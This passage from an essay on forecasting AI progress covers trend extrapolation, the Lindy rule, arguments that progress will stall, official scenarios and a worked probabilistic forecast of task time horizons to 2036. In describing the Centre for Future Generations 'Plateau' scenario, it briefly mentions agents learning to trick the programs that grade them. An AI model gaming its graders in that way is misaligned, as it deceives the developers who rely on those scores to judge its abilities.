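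The IEA's baseline scenario assumed that governments would only continue their existing policies, so the IEA could say that it wasn't a forecast. But in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, Jonathan Koomey, who studies energy and computing, finds that this assumption doesn't explain the flat lines. Solar panels had become 20% to 25% cheaper each time total production doubled, so even constant yearly installations would have lowered prices and attracted more buyers. Koomey suspects that the model contained arbitrary limits on how much solar power a grid could take.

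The agency's five-year forecasts for renewable energy had the same fault. Carbon Brief's *How have IEA renewable forecasts changed* found that they consistently showed growth falling in the first year and then continuing at a steady, lower rate, although growth had risen every year for a decade. The IEA's projections of total energy demand, however, were largely accurate, according to a pv magazine article by Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University, who studied every Outlook from 1993 to 2022.

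Solar installations have stopped growing, at least for a while. Øvrebø (2026), in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*, reports that the IEA expects 547 gigawatts of installations in 2026, 14% less than in 2025 and the first fall in over a decade. (Figures from the consultancy GlobalData, cited in Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026), show an earlier fall in 2018.) The main cause is a Chinese reform that forces solar and wind producers to sell their power on the open market, at much lower prices than before. In August, BloombergNEF still expected 649 gigawatts, but it later cut its forecast to 556. The IEA and BloombergNEF both expect growth to resume in 2027, but they expect annual installations to reach only about the 2025 level by 2030.

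A 2018 prediction that annual solar additions would plateau was wrong for seven years. Additions have since levelled off, so a mid-2026 forecast of continued growth was wrong within months, although total solar capacity is still rising quickly.

Alexander's second example is the United Nations' projections of birth rates. In countries where birth rates were falling, the UN repeatedly predicted that the decline would slow, but the rates kept falling at the same pace. South Korea's birth rate may have levelled off in 2025, while those of Colombia and Chile are still falling.

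Alexander's counterexample is airspeed records. They rose through three or four generations of technology, from propellers to jets, each of which improved until it neared its limits and a better one replaced it. The last generation reached about 3,500 km/h, and the record has stood since 1976. Alexander thinks a good engineer could have worked out the limit of those engines, and a good economist could have predicted that no country would pay to develop their successors. The lack of funding matters as well as the technical limit, because earlier engines had also reached their limits without ending the trend.

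Alexander picked these cases to make a point, so they can't show how often trends continue. Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies are a better sample for that. But the solar and airspeed trends both broke for reasons that someone could have stated in advance, and a forecaster who expects a stall only because growth has gone on long enough hasn't given a reason of that kind.

### Deriving the Lindy rule

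Alexander recommends the *Lindy rule* for processes that nobody understands well enough to model. Under this rule, a process has an even chance of continuing for at least as long as it has already lasted. The name comes from a New York delicatessen where people speculated about how long comedians' careers would last.

Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that the rule can come from uncertainty about a constant risk. Suppose that a trend has the same risk k of breaking in every year, but nobody knows k. The chance of surviving T years is then e^(−kT). A forecaster who starts by treating all values of k as equally likely should, after T years without a break, weight each value by e^(−kT), because a high risk would probably have ended the trend by now. The chance of at least t more years is the average of e^(−kt) with those weights. Integrating over all values of k from zero upwards gives

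P(at least t more years) = ∫e^(−k(T+t))dk / ∫e^(−kT)dk = [1/(T+t)] / [1/T] = T/(T+t)

When t equals T, the result is one half. Here, as the trend continues, the forecaster learns that the risk is probably low, but the risk itself doesn't fall. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, reach the same formula by dividing time into shorter and shorter periods and applying Laplace's rule of succession, an old method for estimating the chance of something that has never happened.

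The rule gives a process's median remaining life, although Alexander describes it as how long the process will last "on average". The mean is infinite under this formula because a few processes last extremely long. Ord shows that if the mean remaining life equals the age, the probability of continuing becomes [T/(T+t)]², which makes an early break considerably more likely.

### What the rule gives for AI

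The record of time horizons begins in 2019, so T is seven years. The chance that the trend lasts two more years is 7/9, which leaves a 22% chance of a break, as Alexander says. (The version based on the mean gives 40%.) He doesn't extend the calculation to ten years, where the chance of a break is 10/17, or 59%.

A different starting year changes the answer a lot. The table adds 2012, when deep learning took off, and 2024, when reasoning models arrived.

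| Trend dated from | Age in 2026 | Chance of a break within two years | Chance of a break within ten years | Even chance of a break by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 14 years | 13% | 42% | 2040 |
| 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 59% | 2033 |
| 2024 | 2 years | 50% | 83% | 2028 |

The rule therefore gives reason not to assume either an imminent stall or ten unbroken years of progress. Even for the 2019 trend, the chance of a break in the next year is only one in eight. But the rule makes ten more years likelier than not only if the trend is already more than ten years old, so anyone who treats continuation until 2036 as the safe default has to date the trend from before 2016.

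A trend can also break upward. Alexander applies the rule to the time until a trend changes shape, and time horizons changed shape in 2024, when they began growing faster. A forecaster who assumes that one doubling time will hold until 2036 should therefore use the last row, which gives a 17% chance that it will. Sevilla and Erdil have a version for processes that have already had breaks, which squares T/(T+t) after one break. Applied to the period since 2019, with the 2024 acceleration as the only break, it also gives 17%.

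Someone who cares only about slowdowns can restate the trend as "time horizons double at least every seven months", which has been true on average since 2019. An acceleration doesn't break this trend, so it is seven years old, and the rule gives a 59% chance of a slowdown by 2036. The trend would reach a time horizon of one working year in mid-2030, and the rule gives a 66% chance that it lasts that long. Alexander has this kind of claim in mind, since he is arguing with people who say that AI will never reach a given level.

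AI capability has not had a multiyear stall since at least 2012, so Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives a 13% chance that one begins within two years and a 42% chance within ten. The ten-year figure may be too high. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the formula overstates the chance of an event when the record is short and there is other reason to expect a long wait. Farmer and Lafond's data provide such a reason, since most of the technologies they started with kept improving for decades.

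### Whether the choice of trend is arbitrary

A critic can object that the rule gives whatever answer the forecaster wants, because the forecaster chooses what to count as the trend. For instance, a sceptic can argue that the world will probably stay as it is by treating the absence of AGI as the trend. Nobody has built AGI in the 70 years since AI research began in 1956, so the rule gives a chance of 10/80, or about 13%, that this trend ends within ten years. That is close to the 8% in the Open Philanthropy report, which used related methods.

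Karnofsky faces the same difficulty with economic growth. World output has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, which makes a sudden acceleration look very unlikely. But growth has mostly sped up over economic history, and one model that extends this longer record predicts explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Karnofsky admits that the two-century record makes him especially sceptical of transformative AI by 2036.

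The claim limits the choice of start date, though. Someone who says that deep learning will keep producing better systems can date the trend from 2012, while someone who says that time horizons will keep doubling every four months has only about two years of evidence. The 59% and the 13% are also compatible, because time horizons could keep growing for ten years without anyone building AGI.

Even with a clear definition, the rule does badly near the end of a trend. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* gives the example of bathing machines, wooden carts that people rolled down to the sea so that swimmers could change in private. The earliest evidence of them is from 1735, and they had almost vanished by the early 1920s. In 1920 the rule would have given them an even chance of lasting another 185 years, although their decline was already visible at the beach.

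### What known limits change

Every exponential trend eventually ends, and the Lindy rule already accounts for this by giving a seven-year-old trend only a 7% chance of lasting another hundred years. This fact supports a forecast about the next decade only when combined with a reason to expect the trend to end within that time.

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, raises the more serious objection that the formula is right only if the observer has no idea of any relevant time scale. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott had defended the formula by arguing that an observer is equally likely to arrive at any point in a thing's lifetime. Caves shows that this argument works only if the observer doesn't know the thing's age. Once the age is known, the forecast depends on what the observer believes about how long such things usually last.

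In 1999, Caves tested Gott's confidence in his formula by offering him bets on six dogs, each over ten years old. The formula gave each dog an even chance of reaching twice its age. Caves offered to bet $1,000 on each dog that it wouldn't, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, and Gott declined. All six dogs had died by 2008, as would be expected from how long dogs normally live.

AI progress has time scales too. On current trends, the cost of the largest training run would reach a tenth of world output in the early 2030s, whatever the age of the trend. Ord's paper suggests a rough way to adjust for growing risks. If the risk of a break rises in proportion to a trend's age, the probability of survival is again [T/(T+t)]². A trend dated from 2019 would then have a 17% chance of lasting until 2036, instead of 41%. Modeling the budget directly is still better where the figures exist, as they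 do for compute.

Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, often comes up in this argument. In an online debate about AI timelines, one participant said that predicting in 1995 that Moore's law would continue was in some sense a confident claim, but that the burden of proof was more on whoever expected it to break. He added that it wasn't totally clear where the burden should lie. His opponent replied that physics gave an approximate end date, since transistors can't be smaller than atoms, and that trusting the trend line alone would have been silly.

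Moore's law supports both continued progress and a stall as the default, but in different decades. Gordon Moore published the trend in 1965, so in 1995 it was 30 years old. The Lindy rule, under which older trends are expected to last longer, gave it a 75% chance of ten more years, and it did continue that long. The roboticist Rodney Brooks considers Moore's law over after a run of fifty years. At that age, the rule would have given an 83% chance of ten more, so it gave its highest probability when the physical limit was closest. Yet AI chips have continued to deliver more computing per dollar, partly through changes in design, so the limit on transistors did not stop progress in the quantity that AI developers care about.

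The opponent in that debate then asked for a different kind of justification. Suppose someone once gave an 80% chance that AGI was more than 15 years away, and five years later gives a 50% chance that it will arrive within ten. Their probability for the same date has risen from 20% to 50%. To justify that change, they need evidence at least four times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't, and they should be able to say what it is. This is a fair demand, and it applies equally to someone who becomes confident that progress will stall. Moving from the rule's 13% chance of a stall within two years to 50% requires evidence about seven times as likely if the stall is coming as if it isn't.

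### Reasoning from causes and from difficulty

Some critics reject default assumptions based on a trend's age altogether. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* includes the argument that nobody should extend a trend without explaining what causes it. A car that has just started accelerating would eventually exceed the speed of light if it kept accelerating, but nobody expects that because everyone knows how cars work.

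That is a good reason to prefer a causal model where one exists, as it does for compute. But nobody has a causal model of how often researchers will make discoveries, so forecasters need a default assumption for that part, and assuming that researchers will find nothing more is also a default.

*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a companion to Alexander's article, addresses the claim that AGI must be far away because language models can't get there without a fundamentally new method. Its list of landmark discoveries includes modern deep learning in 2010, the Transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024, with gaps of seven, five and two years. Recent advances tend to look more important than they will later, so the gaps may not be shrinking. But even a seven-year wait would end before 2036. A sceptic who relies on a missing discovery needs to explain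 why it will take longer than the earlier ones.

In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, proposes forecasting from estimates of how hard tasks are instead of from trends. He points out that forecasters who start from existing systems tend to imagine slightly better versions of them. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne thought that computers could do only what a programmer could spell out in rules. Andrew Ng's 2016 table of AI's abilities doesn't mention programming, mathematics or answering questions, which were among AI's most important uses by 2025. Erdil has the same complaint about the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise output by only 0.7% in ten years, though he considers it reasonable for better large language models ("LLMs, but better").

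His alternative starts from the human brain, which proves that a system with certain resources can do everything people do. The brain performs perhaps 10^15 operations a second, and a person has lived for about a billion seconds by the age of 30, so 10^24 operations should be enough to train such a system. AI developers passed that amount around 2023, and for most tasks they have as much data as a person sees, but they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

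Evolution found an algorithm for human-level intelligence using at most about 10^45 operations, while AI developers had probably used between 10^26 and 10^30 in total by early 2025. Erdil assumes that developers are equally likely to succeed at each power of ten between their total so far and 10^45. He expected that total to grow 1,000-fold by 2030, which would cover three of the 15 to 19 remaining powers of ten and give them a 16% to 20% chance of success. He halves this because the model may be wrong, which leaves a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the true chance is significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

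This is useful for abilities that don't yet have a trend, but it doesn't avoid arbitrary starting assumptions. Spreading the probability evenly over powers of ten expresses ignorance, much like the assumptions behind the Lindy rule. Lowering the upper limit from 10^45 to 10^40 would raise the chance from 20% to 30% for a developer who starts at 10^30. Erdil also grants that extrapolation is often more reliable for the rate of progress on tasks AI can already do to some extent. Most of his examples of failed extrapolation involve people who misjudged which tasks AI would learn, and few involve measured trends that broke.

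Erdil's method can't easily produce a forecast of a stall. Each further tenfold increase in total compute adds five to seven percentage points to the undiscounted chance of success, so slower growth in compute postpones human-level AI without ruling it out. To forecast a stall with this model, a forecaster has to argue that the missing algorithm is much harder to find than Erdil assumes and that existing methods will stop improving in the meantime.

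### What each side has to show

A forecaster who expects the present trend to continue has to show that its inputs can keep growing, or that something will replace them. This is much easier to show for the next two or three years than for 2036. By then, better algorithms, cheaper chips or automated research would have to make up for slower growth in training compute.

A forecaster who expects a stall has to name a mechanism, a date and the measure that will stop growing. "China's new pricing rules will reduce solar installations in 2026" would have been a good forecast, because people could check the rules, estimate their effect on prices and see within a year whether it was right, whereas "Solar power can't grow like this forever" would have been useless in 2018. For AI, the mechanism also has to cut growth to about zero, and the forecaster has to explain why, as with airspeed, nobody will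 find a way around it for years.

Someone who can do neither should spread their probability over many possible dates for a break. Under the Lindy rule, a trend that began in 2019 has a 22% chance of breaking before the end of 2028, a 37% chance of breaking between then and 2036, and a 41% chance of breaking later.

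## Testing a particular argument that progress will stall

Six questions help show whether a prediction of a stall can be checked. The table answers them for a real stall that the OECD uses as a historical parallel. Airliner speeds rose sharply between 1930 and 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots.

| Question | Answer for airliners |
|---|---|
| Which quantity stalls? | The cruising speed of passenger aircraft |
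| By what mechanism? | Drag rises steeply near the speed of sound |
| When, and by how much? | Around 1960, as jets approach that speed; growth falls to about zero |
| What could substitute? | Supersonic airliners, which engineers can build but airlines can't run cheaply |
| What sign should already be visible? | Each extra knot costs more fuel than the last |
| What result would refute the claim? | Regular supersonic flights at ordinary fares |

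Someone who gave these answers in 1960 would have been right for more than sixty years. AI sceptics have most often been wrong on the fourth question.

### Are the gains confined to tasks a computer can check?

Developers can train models heavily on tasks that a program can check, but hardly at all on work that may take years to judge, such as choosing a research direction. Much professional work is hard to judge quickly. According to this argument, models' ability at open-ended work will stall even if their scores keep rising in programming and mathematics, where Epoch AI found its clearest signs of acceleration.

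The results of METR's November 2026 tests of judgement fit this argument. Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Their evaluation project, CRUX, gives agents long, messy assignments. In its first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers the agents wrote.

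These results measure the level of ability, while a stall is a claim about its growth. Designs may be improving even if none has yet met the researchers' standard for usefulness. Scoring arguments is a more promising way to measure progress, because researchers can see how close a model comes to human performance. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on a set of rated conceptual arguments, probably the same task. Repeating the test with each new model would show a trend.

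A growing gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks doesn't imply a stall either. Suppose time horizons double every seven months on verifiable tasks and every 14 months on open-ended ones. Over ten years the ratio between the two horizons grows 380-fold, but the horizon for open-ended tasks also grows 380-fold. Kapoor and colleagues themselves expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly.

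AI's ability to do open-ended tasks seems to be rising. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too. In the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the results of freelance projects, the best announced score is now 41.3%. Even in Naam's sceptical comparison, the length of real work tasks that OpenAI's agents could handle was growing, though slowly.

Some of the unevenness also has causes other than whether a computer can check the answer. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that, in its own research, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. A program can usually test whether such code is correct and fast, so the difficulty probably has more to do with the size of the software and with unwritten knowledge.

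OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. That suggests a 50% time horizon of around three hours, about a ninth of METR's 27 hours. If that fraction stayed the same and horizons kept doubling every seven months, the horizon on real research would trail METR's by a little under two years. Growth would be slower on real research only if the fraction shrank.

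OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a more favourable picture. In September, the company announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But the system works under human direction, and people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Automatic feedback is hardest to provide for those two parts of research.

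Grading by another model against written criteria could substitute for automatic checking, as could judgements collected from experts. Skills learned on verifiable tasks may also carry over to other tasks, although the OECD reports that gains from reasoning training appear to generalise less well than gains from pretraining. The recovery in pretraining since early 2026 is therefore important to this argument, because pretraining doesn't need verifiable tasks.

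A sceptic could make the claim testable by predicting that leading models in 2029 will be no better at scoring arguments than leading models were in 2026. Steady improvement over several generations of models would refute the claim. If the prediction came true, it would show a stall in judgement, but AI could still make large gains in software, mathematics and the parts of AI research that a computer can check.

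### Has reinforcement learning given a one-time gain?

A second argument is that developers made rapid progress cheaply by expanding reinforcement learning from a tiny scale, and can't do so again. Ord made the most detailed case for this in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025).

Ord started from two charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1, showing its scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. Using 100 times as much computing to let the model reason for longer raised its score from roughly 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning only doubled the score, from roughly 33% to 66%. Going from 20% to 80% would therefore take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Similarly, for OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

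The likely reason is that reinforcement learning gives a model little information. In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every word it predicts, but in reinforcement learning it may get only one score for a solution thousands of words long. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an earlier essay by Ord, estimates that a model can learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less per hour of training from reinforcement learning than from pretraining.

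This inefficiency mattered little at first because reinforcement learning used so little compute. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times that of pretraining. Once the two use the same amount, a further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 2 to 11 times that of pretraining, a 5.5-fold increase. Ord estimated that developers had already expanded reinforcement learning about a million-fold while at most doubling their total training compute. Another million-fold increase would multiply the total by about a million.

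Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning beyond GPT-5, from using 10 or 100 times as much reinforcement learning. After that, he expected cheap gains to end. Developers could still let models reason for longer, but they would have to pay for the extra computation every time someone used the model.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that letting models reason for longer is often more efficient, but disputes how long the problem will last. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its original charts, and the slopes are based on few data points. Better training methods can also change the slope. In one small-scale experiment, a newer method gained more than twice as much from each tenfold increase in compute as an older one. If the same held for the largest models, Ord's 10,000-fold increase would shrink to 100-fold.

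The cost of reaching a *given* level of capability also falls quickly. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about five million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, but Epoch AI calculates that the total cost still fell about threefold in those eight months. Its rough estimate of the general trend is a five- to tenfold fall each year. At the tenfold rate, a task that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it might cost $500 two years later. Part of this trend may come from small models that do better on benchmarks than in practice, and models below a certain size may be unable to work well as general agents.

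Reinforcement learning now takes most training compute, which is the warning sign in Ord's argument, but the slowdown hasn't appeared. METR's time horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months in November 2026, a year after Ord's paper. That doesn't refute Ord, who allowed for another jump or two without saying how large they would be. But Ord also described pretraining as stalled, and its gains have since recovered, so developers have at least one substitute for reinforcement learning.

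Even Ord's figures imply a slowdown rather than a stall. On one of the constrained paths, training compute grows 10,000-fold by 2036. If reinforcement learning kept its share, its compute would also grow 10,000-fold, enough for another improvement as large as the climb from 20% to 80%. Ord estimates that pretraining compute grew about 100-fold with each new generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4, so a 10,000-fold increase would be enough for two more generations if developers could find enough useful data. These estimates exclude any gains from better methods.

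The argument should be easier to judge by the end of 2028. Compute for reinforcement learning can no longer grow much faster than total compute, so reinforcement learning's contribution to progress should weaken soon. If time horizons still double at least every seven months throughout 2027 and 2028, the one-time gain from scaling up reinforcement learning was either larger than Ord thought or less important than what replaced it.

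### Could governments or a war halt development?

Neither of these technical arguments rules out growth by other means, but a political halt could restrict several methods at once. A war or blockade could cut off the supply of chips, a government could forbid large training runs, or several governments could agree to pause.

Chip supply is the most concrete case, because one company in Taiwan makes all the leading AI chips. Suppose that deliveries stopped in 2028 and that existing chips kept working. The model by Whitfill and colleagues, in which algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments, gives a rough idea of the effect. With a constant amount of compute, each improvement in algorithms would still be harder to find than the last. If efficiency were growing threefold a year at the start, and β were 1, it would afterwards grow by a fixed amount each year:

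A(t) = A(0)·(1 + 1.1t)

Here t is the number of years since deliveries stopped, and 1.1 is the natural logarithm of 3. In that model, doubling the time horizon takes about 4.7 times as much effective compute. The first doubling would take a little over three years and the second nearly 16 more, which is close to a stall.

Developers could partly offset the lost supply by using a larger share of existing chips for their biggest training runs. A tenfold increase in that share would give a one-time increase in horizons of about 2.8-fold. Progress would also be faster if AI researchers could make up for running fewer experiments, which the model assumes they can't. New factories elsewhere would eventually restore supply, so a stall that began in 2028 might be over by 2036.

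Regulation could have a much smaller effect on capability, depending on what it restricts. *The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, includes a scenario in which the United States, the EU and China ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and companies then release more powerful closed models. Local opposition may only delay construction, as in the OECD's example of a data centre in Chile that was on hold until its developers had dealt with concerns about water.

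A halt in one country wouldn't stop the others. If the leading country stopped all development and its closest rival were a year behind, the best system in the world would stay the same for about a year and then improve at the rival's pace. A lasting pause would need the agreement of every country able to train leading models, and a way to detect cheating.

An agreed pause may become more likely if AI progresses faster. In response to METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, Mowshowitz warned of a probable catastrophe and pointed out that people could stop the laboratories or the laboratories could choose to stop. OpenAI says that whether to pursue rapid self-improvement must depend on informed democratic choices. A forecaster who simulates many possible futures should therefore include more pauses in those with very fast progress. This would reduce the probability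 of the most extreme outcomes for 2036 more than it would change the median.

The length of a pause matters as much as its probability. On the seven-month doubling trend, a two-year pause with no catching up afterwards would make the 2036 time horizon about 11 times shorter, though still over 10,000 times as long as today's. A forecaster who expects a political stall should state how long it will last and what it will prevent, so that the forecast can be tested. For example, they could predict that nobody will train a model with more than 10^28 operations before 2033.

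### Stalls and slowdowns in official scenarios

Governments and think tanks often include a stall or slowdown among their scenarios so that officials can prepare for it. The table compares four of these scenarios with the state of AI in late 2026.

| Scenario | Assumption about capability | Have events passed it? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, "Progress Stalls" | Four-hour software tasks in 2030, twice the 2025 level | Yes, probably before publication |
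| OECD, "Progress Slows" | Two-day software tasks in 2030 | Nearly, if a day means 24 hours |
| UK government, "Slow Burn" | AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks in 2030 | Impossible to tell without a list of tasks |
| Centre for Future Generations, "Plateau" | Progress flattens by late 2026 as data and investment run short | Yes |

The OECD published its scenarios in February 2026, using evidence up to October 2025. In the "Progress Stalls" scenario, it assumed that AI would reach double its current time horizon and then stop improving. METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed four hours in December 2025, and by late February even the lower end of its interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was above four hours.

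The "Progress Slows" scenario assumes that each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before. If the time horizon is two hours in late 2025 and the first doubling takes about seven months, the horizon reaches roughly 30 to 50 hours in mid-2030. The OECD's "two days" must therefore mean about 48 hours of human work, or six working days. METR's 27-hour horizon is less than one doubling below that, although it comes from a different set of tasks. Even if each doubling took 14 months from now on, AI would reach the scenario's 2030 level by the end of 2027.

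The OECD's reasons for a possible stall are less out of date than its numbers. They include weaker returns from larger models, reasoning skills that don't generalise, limits on compute and data, falling investment, public caution and government policy. But the OECD also says that some useful new algorithms are likely to appear by 2030, and that even disappointing returns from scaling would probably bring some improvement. Both points count against a stall much more than against a slowdown. The OECD calls all its scenarios plausible because the evidence can't rule any of them out, but it assigns them no probabilities, so a planner shouldn't cite "Progress Stalls" as a forecast.

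The UK government published its "Slow Burn" scenario in June 2026, when it already knew about the 12-hour horizon. In the report, it expects AI capabilities to keep increasing, and adds that developers could find better ways to integrate AI into products even after a significant slowdown. A second scenario, "Open Frontier", has the same slow progress but much more disruption, because more people use AI and security measures work less well. Both scenarios leave out any intervention by the UK government so that officials can use them to test policies. Neither describes a stall, and the report gives no likelihoods.

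"Plateau" is the easiest of the four to check because it has a dated timeline. In *The future of AI*, high-quality data run short, agents learn to trick the programs that grade them, adoption is slow and investors lose interest. By late 2026, companies lack the data and money to train ever-larger models. In reality, the largest technology companies were on course to increase capital spending by about 75% in 2026, and METR measured faster progress. The scenario correctly predicted that post-training would take up most AI computing, and its explanation of why automatic graders don't generalise is a good version of the argument about verifiable tasks.

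The plateau isn't necessarily permanent even within the scenario. In 2027, a fictional company trains a model with five times as much compute as any previous public model. In one ending the gains are modest and an AI winter follows, while in the other the gamble succeeds and rivals match the result within months. In the second ending, progress pauses for a year or so, which would barely affect a forecast for 2036.

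Planners can still use the stall scenarios if they update the starting point. A stall that begins in 2027 would leave the world with AI that can do software tasks lasting several days, rather than the four hours in the original scenarios. A government that prepared for the original scenarios would have prepared for weaker AI than it already has.

### A stall hidden in an economic estimate

A forecaster can also treat AI's present level as fixed without mentioning a stall. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) over ten years. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect by the average cost saving on those tasks.

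About 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value, were exposed to AI, and firms could profitably automate 23% of those. That left 4.6% of all tasks. AI saved about 27% of labour costs in the experiments that Acemoglu used, and labour accounted for a little over half of total costs, so the overall saving was about 14.4%. The result was

0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

or a productivity gain of 0.66% in ten years.

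The exposure figure came from a 2023 study of which tasks language models of that time could speed up, alone or with extra software built around them. The 27% was the average from two early experiments, one on short writing tasks and one on customer support. The 23% came from a study of computer vision. The calculation therefore covers ten years of AI adoption by firms but mostly holds AI's abilities at about their 2023 level, with no term for better models.

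If AI could affect half of all tasks, firms could profitably automate half of those, and labour cost savings were 50%, the same formula would give a gain of about 6.7%. That is ten times the original estimate, although each input has only about doubled. These inputs are illustrative, but they show how much the estimate depends on whether AI improves.

Acemoglu had reasons for not assuming large improvements. The early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. Many of the remaining tasks depend on context and have no objective measure from which AI could learn, a point close to the argument about verifiable tasks. Accounting for these harder tasks lowered his estimate to 0.53%. He also thought AI was unlikely to transform science within ten years, and told Goldman Sachs in 2024 that nobody could say clearly what doubling AI's capabilities would mean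 for open-ended work such as customer service.

These are reasons to expect slow gains in some kinds of work, but they don't justify assuming 2023 abilities for a period that ends in 2034. The estimate is more useful as a measure of how much the AI of 2023 would add to productivity if firms had ten years to adopt it. To make it a forecast for the AI of 2034, an economist would have to let the exposed share of tasks and the savings change each year, or explain why they would stay the same.

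## Combining the evidence into a forecast and scoring it

By this point, a forecaster has several incompatible accounts of the next ten years. Capability may stall, slow down as compute runs short, stay on its trend or accelerate. It is better to work out what each case implies for 2036, give each a probability, and combine them, because averaging them into a single path would describe a future that hardly anyone expects.

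### A worked example with four cases

The example starts from a 50% time horizon of 27 hours on software tasks like those in METR's latest set and forecasts the horizon in November 2036. Within each case, the number of doublings follows a normal distribution.

| Case | Doublings by 2036 (mean ± standard deviation) | Time horizon at the mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall from early 2029 | 4 ± 2 | 2.6 working months | 15% |
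| Slowdown as inputs run short | 9 ± 2.5 | 7 working years | 45% |
| Seven-month trend continues | 17 ± 3 | 1,800 working years | 20% |
| Acceleration | 30 ± 5 | Too long to mean anything | 20% |

The nine doublings in the slowdown case are the average of four projections: the three with constrained training compute and the one in which compute growth halves in 2030. Thirty doublings is slightly fewer than a constant doubling time of 3.6 months would give.

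The weights and standard deviations are judgements, but each weight should have a reason that someone else can dispute. The two cases in which growth slows get 60% between them, because the Lindy rule gives the trend since 2019 a 59% chance of slowing by 2036 and the cost of training runs also suggests a slowdown. The stall gets only 15% because most technical arguments for it, when worked through, imply a slowdown instead, and bringing growth close to zero would probably take a long political halt or the loss of the chip supply. The other 40% is split evenly because estimates of how strongly AI research feeds on itself lie on both sides of the threshold for runaway growth.

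The chance that the horizon H exceeds some length x is the weighted sum of the chances in the four cases:

P(H > x) = w1·P1(H > x) + w2·P2(H > x) + w3·P3(H > x) + w4·P4(H > x)

For one working year, the chance is 13% in the stall case, 87% in the slowdown case and practically 100% in the other two. The total is 0.15 × 0.13 + 0.45 × 0.87 + 0.20 + 0.20, or 81%.

The next table changes one weight at a time and shrinks the other three in proportion.

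| Weights | 10th percentile | Median | Chance of more than 1 working year | Chance of more than 10 working years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 3.3 working months | 25 working years | 81% | 59% |
| Stall raised to 30% | 1.4 working months | 8 working years | 69% | 48% |
| Acceleration raised to 40% | 5.6 working months | 730 working years | 86% | 69% |

Doubling the weight on acceleration makes the median about 30 times as long, but raises the chance of passing one working year by only five percentage points. The median is unstable because it falls between the slowdown and trend cases, where there is little probability, so a small change in the weights moves it a lot. This makes the median a poor summary of a forecast with several distinct cases, and the forecaster should publish the chances of passing particular levels.

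The lower tail depends mostly on the weight given to a stall. The 90th percentile is above a million working years in all three rows, which means only that the scale is no longer useful there.

### Panels, tournaments and markets

Other people's forecasts are a check on such weights. An *expert panel* questions the same specialists repeatedly, which shows when and why they change their minds. A *forecasting tournament* scores its participants, who often include *superforecasters*, people with unusually accurate records in earlier tournaments. In a *prediction market*, traders buy contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens, so the price is roughly the probability that traders give the event.

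*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports that prediction markets had become a multi-billion-dollar industry by mid-2026. But they are badly suited to ten-year questions. A trader who can earn 4% a year elsewhere should pay only about 68 cents for a contract certain to pay $1 in ten years. Unless the market pays interest, its long-range prices will be too low.

Sarma and colleagues, who reviewed the field in early 2026, call its infrastructure immature. Too few forecasts have resolved for anyone to know whether events that forecasters call 30% likely happen 30% of the time. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, nobody has a continuous view of what models can do, and outsiders rarely test the models that influence policy. According to the review, officials make little use of forecasts because a 20% chance of some event doesn't show whether a given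 policy would change that chance. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend asking conditional questions, such as how a forecast would differ under another level of investment.

### How human forecasters have done

The few forecasts whose dates have passed mostly underestimated AI progress. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran a forecasting contest with cash prizes for predicting AI benchmark scores. For June 2022 the forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, and the best model scored 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. They had expected MATH scores to pass 50% by 2025, about three years later than they did.

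The Forecasting Research Institute held a larger tournament in 2022, with 169 experts and superforecasters. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had come due. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

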